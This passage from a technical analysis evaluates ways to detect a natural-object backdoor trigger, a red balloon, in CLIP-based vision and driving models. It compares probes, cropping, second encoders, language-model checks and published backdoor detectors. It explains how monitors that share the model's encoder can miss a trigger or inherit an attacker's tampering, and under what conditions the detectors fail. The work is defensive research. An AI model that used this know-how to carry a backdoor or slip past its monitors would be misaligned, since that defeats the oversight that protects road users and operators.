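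Adding prompts for similar objects doesn't help with objects that nobody has named. It can also make the detector miss a small balloon next to a large red light, because the traffic light prompt will score higher. It also doesn't reliably tell which of two objects is red. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* measured this weakness in text comparisons.

Road works without cones may have no single object that a prompt can name. A prompt such as "road works without traffic cones" may score high on pictures that do show cones, because it contains the words "traffic cones".

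A more elaborate method checks which word of a caption doesn't fit the picture. Nam, Im and colleagues (2024), in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, calculated for each attention head $h$ in layer $l$ of the text encoder

$$R_l^h=\frac{\partial\,\text{score}}{\partial A_l^h}\odot A_l^h$$

where $A_l^h$ holds the head's attention between the parts of the caption and $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. They averaged the results over the heads of the last three layers to get one value per word. A negative value means that more attention to the word would lower the score, which suggests that the word is wrong.

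The method was tested on FOIL, a set of COCO captions in which one noun may have been swapped for a similar one, such as "bicycle" for "car". With a large CLIP model, it correctly identified the swapped word 83.6% of the time. Adding the word values to the ordinary score raised average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, from 0.763 to 0.806. With a smaller model, average precision rose only from 0.707 to 0.714.

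On HAT, a set of 400 captions written by other models, the method scored 0.360 with the large model, while the smaller model's plain score reached 0.385. The method therefore seems to work best when a single noun is wrong, such as "balloon" for a traffic light. However, the FOIL captions describe whole scenes, and the method has fewer words to compare in a prompt for a single object.

### Probes trained with hard negatives

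A linear probe for balloons can learn to ignore redness and roundness if its training set contains enough images of red traffic lights without balloons. The gain over prompts can be large, and was 22 points for German traffic signs. But a probe can't recover a difference that the encoder has lost, and it may still fail on similar objects that weren't in the training set.

The probe's output also needs correcting for how rare the target is. Suppose half of the training photographs showed a balloon, and let $p$ be the probability that the probe gives for a new image. If the real share of frames with a balloon is $\pi$, the odds that this frame shows one are

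$$\frac{P(\text{balloon})}{P(\text{no balloon})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 10 in a million frames contain a balloon, a probe output of 99.9% corresponds to odds of about 0.01, or a probability of about 1%. The formula assumes that the training negatives have the same mix as the negatives in ordinary use. A training set full of hard negatives has a different mix, so the builder should also check the probe's output on ordinary footage.

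### Cropping

Cropping makes small objects larger and removes much of the scene. The balloon that was three pixels wide in a photograph of 20 metres of street is about 17 pixels wide in a crop that covers 4 metres, if the camera recorded that much detail. In the cone detector's case, a close crop of a barrier leaves out the asphalt and the excavator.

But the barrier is still in the crop, so any confusion due to shared meaning remains. Cropping also gives the detector more chances to err. If it processes 50 crops per frame and fires wrongly on 0.1% of them, with independent errors, it will give a false alarm on 4.9% of frames. Overlapping crops tend to share errors, which lowers this rate, but the builder still has to choose the threshold based on the false alarm rate per frame, not per crop.

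### Stored photographs and a second encoder

CLIP's image-to-image similarity can check a decision based on text. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) first have CLIP choose a class with text prompts, then compare the image with the average embedding of 16 training photographs of that class. The confidence score is the probability that CLIP assigned to the class plus the image's cosine similarity to that average. If CLIP calls a dog a seaplane, the image's similarity to the seaplane average should be low.

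In their example for these two classes, the gap between right and wrong is 0.13 with text and 0.29 with images. The gaps are on different scales, so the larger one doesn't necessarily separate the classes better.

The main results cover ten datasets. For each score, Dong and colleagues set a threshold that accepts 95% of CLIP's correct predictions, then measured the percentage of wrong predictions that also pass. To compare images, they tried CLIP's own encoder, DINOv2, and MoCo v2. The last two learn from images without captions.

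| Confidence score | Average of ten datasets | Flowers | Car models | Aircraft models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 70.1 | 64.0 | 72.3 | 85.6 |
| Text and CLIP images | 63.2 | 54.9 | 67.7 | 81.5 |
| Text and MoCo v2 images | 63.4 | 53.4 | 72.3 | 84.3 |
| Text and DINOv2 images | 54.5 | 30.1 | 70.6 | 83.2 |

DINOv2 gives the best average by far, but more than half of the wrong predictions still pass. It helps a lot with flowers but very little with cars and aircraft, where CLIP's own encoder does better. This fits the earlier comparison, where caption training helped with car models but not with flowers. DINOv2 may therefore be poor at telling red balloons from red traffic lights if it also groups images by colour and shape.

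Comparing images with both CLIP and DINOv2 reduced the share for flowers further, to 23.6%. One stored photograph per class was enough to beat the text score, and the gain mostly levelled off after four.

The stored photographs also need to resemble the scenes where the detector will run. On Waterbirds, where the background often misleads the classifier, using stored photographs had a smaller advantage over the text score when they came from the biased training set. When they came from the same source as the test photographs, the share of wrong predictions that passed fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

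Every photograph in these tests belongs to one of the classes, so the results apply to mistakes such as confusing one flower with another. A balloon detector mostly receives pictures without balloons, so its gain could be larger or smaller.

### A language model as a second check

A multimodal language model can answer a direct question, such as whether a frame shows a balloon, and it usually has access to the patch vectors. Because it is slow, it would probably check only the frames that the first detector flags.

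In the million-frame example, if this check accepts 95% of the real balloons and rejects 90% of the false alarms, about nine correct alarms and 290 false ones remain, a precision of 3%. The check would have to reject 99.7% of the false alarms to reach 50% precision. The false alarms are all pictures that have already misled one detector, so the model's error rate on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to its performance on them.

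Language models also report objects that aren't there. The DASH search found hundreds of thousands of photographs that cause this error, and *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap* (2026) proposes a self-checking method to counter it. The question to the model should probably be what the red object is, with no mention of a balloon, because naming the object may encourage a "Yes".

### Monitors that share the model's encoder

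Two detectors remove few errors if they make the same ones. Suppose each fires wrongly on 2% of red lights, and the system raises an alarm only if both fire. With individual error rates $a$ and $b$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their errors, the joint rate is

$$P(\text{both wrong})=ab+\rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

If the two detectors' errors are independent, both fail on 0.04% of frames, and the 2,000 false alarms at red lights drop to 40. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, about 1,020 remain. If the detectors always fail on the same frames, the second one removes no false alarms.

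A monitor that shares an encoder with the model it checks is likely to make errors that are correlated with the model's. The monitor's classifier $g$ and the rest of the model $h$ both take the output of the encoder $f$. If an image $x$ of a balloon and an image $y$ of a traffic light have the same encoder output, $f(x)=f(y)$, then $g(f(x))=g(f(y))$ and $h(f(x))=h(f(y))$, so neither $g$ nor $h$ can tell them apart. If the outputs are only similar, $g$ and $h$ may use different parts of the remaining difference, and one may distinguish the images when the other fails.

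The monitor and the model can also make different errors if the monitor uses CLIP's single vector for the whole image and the model uses the patch vectors. The model may recognise a small balloon that barely affects the single vector, in which case its backdoor activates but the monitor misses the trigger.

Sharing an encoder between the monitor and the language model is most dangerous if an attacker has changed the encoder. In Liu and Zhang's attack, for example, the monitor would receive the same false representation as the language model. A separate copy of the original encoder avoids this problem but still has all of CLIP's ordinary confusions.

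Dong and colleagues' results are indirect evidence on whether a different encoder helps. DINOv2 was a better check than CLIP's own encoder, but that may be because it is a better encoder rather than because it is different. MoCo v2 also differs from CLIP, and on average it did no better than CLIP's own. A direct test would run both detectors on the same hard negatives and compare how often both are wrong with how often that would happen if their errors were independent.

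### CLIP scores as a danger signal in driving

Tetteh and Fleming used frozen CLIP to recognise danger instead of a particular object. They trained simulated cars by trial and error, with a limit on how often they could collide. A number $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalises collisions, and it normally rises only after too many have happened. They wanted $\lambda$ to rise earlier, when CLIP recognises an approaching barrier.

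The danger score is the average of $(\cos+1)/2$ over four prompts, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". After each round of training, the multiplier changes by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+0.035\,(J_C-25)+0.01\,(\bar c-0.5)$$

where $J_C$ is the average collision cost per episode, 25 is the permitted cost and $\bar c$ is the average danger score.

The threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of zero, and CLIP's cosines with text are usually well above zero. Even an empty track scored 0.619, compared with 0.634 for a track with a barrel directly ahead. The last term therefore adds about 0.001 in every round, whether or not there is danger, while a collision cost that exceeds the limit by 10 adds 0.35. In the racing simulator, removing the term changed the average collision cost from 40.2 to 40.7, which is well within chance.

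The full system also uses CLIP to reward safe-looking driving and gives less weight to frames where the prompts are ambiguous. Its best result was on MetaDrive Medium, a simulated road with dense traffic, where the share of test episodes with a collision cost above 100 fell from 41% to 26%. The published 95% interval for the reduction is 5 to 26 points.

That interval treats the 100 episodes per method as independent, although they came from only five trained policies. Four of the five policies did better than the corresponding policy without CLIP, and one did worse. Counting each policy as one observation gives an interval from a reduction of about 44 points to an increase of about 14. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the danger signal from that of the CLIP reward.

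The other two roads showed no clear benefit. The share rose from 30% to 35% on the easy road and fell from 33% to 31% on the hard one. Traffic on the easy road was sparse, and the camera rarely showed a collision coming. On the hard road, other vehicles often hid the danger until it was too late to brake.

The five policies on the hard road had nearly identical average danger scores, between 0.602 and 0.604, although their shares of catastrophic episodes ranged from 0% to 55%. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the CLIP signal didn't cause the differences and attribute them to the way $\lambda$ changed during training. But the average score also didn't distinguish a safe policy from a very dangerous one.

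Their failure cases include barriers partly hidden behind cones, where CLIP underestimated the danger. Others involve unusual camera angles when the car drove close alongside a barrier, or frames with blur, shadows or odd lighting. By their estimate, these cases account for about 10% of the remaining violations on the hardest racing track. None of the cases shows whether a harmless barrier raises the danger score, although the prompt names a barrier and the score could respond to that word alone.

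Another test checked whether the weight given to each frame predicts collisions. The weight depends on the difference between the scores for safe and dangerous prompts. After calibration, frames with a collision had a higher weight than other frames in 82% of comparisons on one track and 78% on another. Without calibration, the figures were 13% and 34%.

Tetteh and Fleming describe the uncalibrated figures as near chance, but chance is 50%, and a figure of 13% means the ranking was mostly backwards. If the difference between the prompts is nearly always positive, as its medians suggest, reversing it would give 87% and 66%. The calibrated weight would then do worse than the reversed difference on the first track and better on the second.

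On the second track, about 1% of frames had a collision. Catching more than 80% of them required a threshold below 0.2, and the median weight in a separate sample from that track was 0.28. At that threshold, more than half of all frames would set off the alarm, so precision would be roughly 2% at best. The labels also mark frames where the car was already touching something, so the test doesn't show how well CLIP predicts a collision.

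Replacing CLIP with Qwen2-VL 7B, a much larger multimodal model, didn't make the cars safer. The average collision cost was 45.5 with Qwen2-VL and 30.5 with CLIP, a difference that could be due to chance, and the cars made far less progress with Qwen2-VL. Tetteh and Fleming attribute this to the larger model's more cautious yes-or-no scores, which weakened the reward for driving.

### Detectors without a named trigger

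A defender often doesn't know which trigger to look for. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore gradually covers the image and checks for a sudden change in the embedding. In an encoder with a backdoor, the trigger dominates the embedding, so covering other parts of the image changes the embedding little at first. Once enough of the trigger is covered, the embedding jumps to a normal one. The embedding of a clean image should change more smoothly.

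The detector divides the image into 256 patches, covers them in random order and uses the first three quarters of the resulting sequence. A clustering algorithm then groups the embeddings, using a radius based on the distances among the first five. The detector reports a backdoor if there is more than one group.

This method detected 83% to 97% of the triggered images in five tests, with false positive rates of 17% to 28%. On a backdoored CLIP Vision Transformer, it detected 95.8% of them, with a false positive rate of 25.8%. Since 5% of the test images had a trigger, its precision was about 16%. In the million-frame example, the same false positive rate would produce more than 250,000 false alarms. Huang and colleagues report that basing the radius on more of the early embeddings brings false positives close to zero but somewhat lowers the detection rate. Strong JPEG compression made the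 method fail completely on the CLIP Vision Transformer.

The main tests of BackdoorIDS used artificial triggers, either small patches or faint patterns over the whole image, and no natural objects. The method also needs the backdoor to be in the encoder. In the driving models that Ni and colleagues tested with LLaVA-1.5, the CLIP encoder stayed frozen, so a balloon would affect the embedding just as it does in ordinary CLIP, and BackdoorIDS would have no special change to detect. It might also give false alarms on clean pictures in which one large object dominates the embedding.

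*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) looks for backdoors planted without changing either of CLIP's encoders. Some users adapt CLIP by training the words of its prompts, and an attacker who does this training for them can plant a backdoor in the resulting text embeddings. For each class, CLIP-Inspector searches for a change to the image that would push the model towards that class. It uses the results to decide whether the model has a backdoor and which class the backdoor targets. The search produces a pattern of changed pixels, so the defender wouldn't necessarily learn that the trigger was, for example, a balloon.

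Stein, Mahyari and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Adversarial Defense*, instead trained two prompts for a clean CLIP model, one for normal images and one for images with a trigger. In each run, they trained on five of six artificial triggers and tested on the sixth, using equal numbers of clean and triggered test images. Average accuracy was about 86% on both small everyday pictures and traffic signs, but only 59% to 60% for a trigger of a few changed pixels. When training and test images came from different datasets, the average fell to about 74% on traffic signs and 75% on everyday pictures.

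Those prompts can learn what added squares, watermarks and noise look like. But a red balloon in a street is an ordinary object, and it is a trigger only because of how one particular model responds to it. A detector that examines the picture without running that model cannot identify the balloon as a trigger unless someone sets it up to look for balloons.
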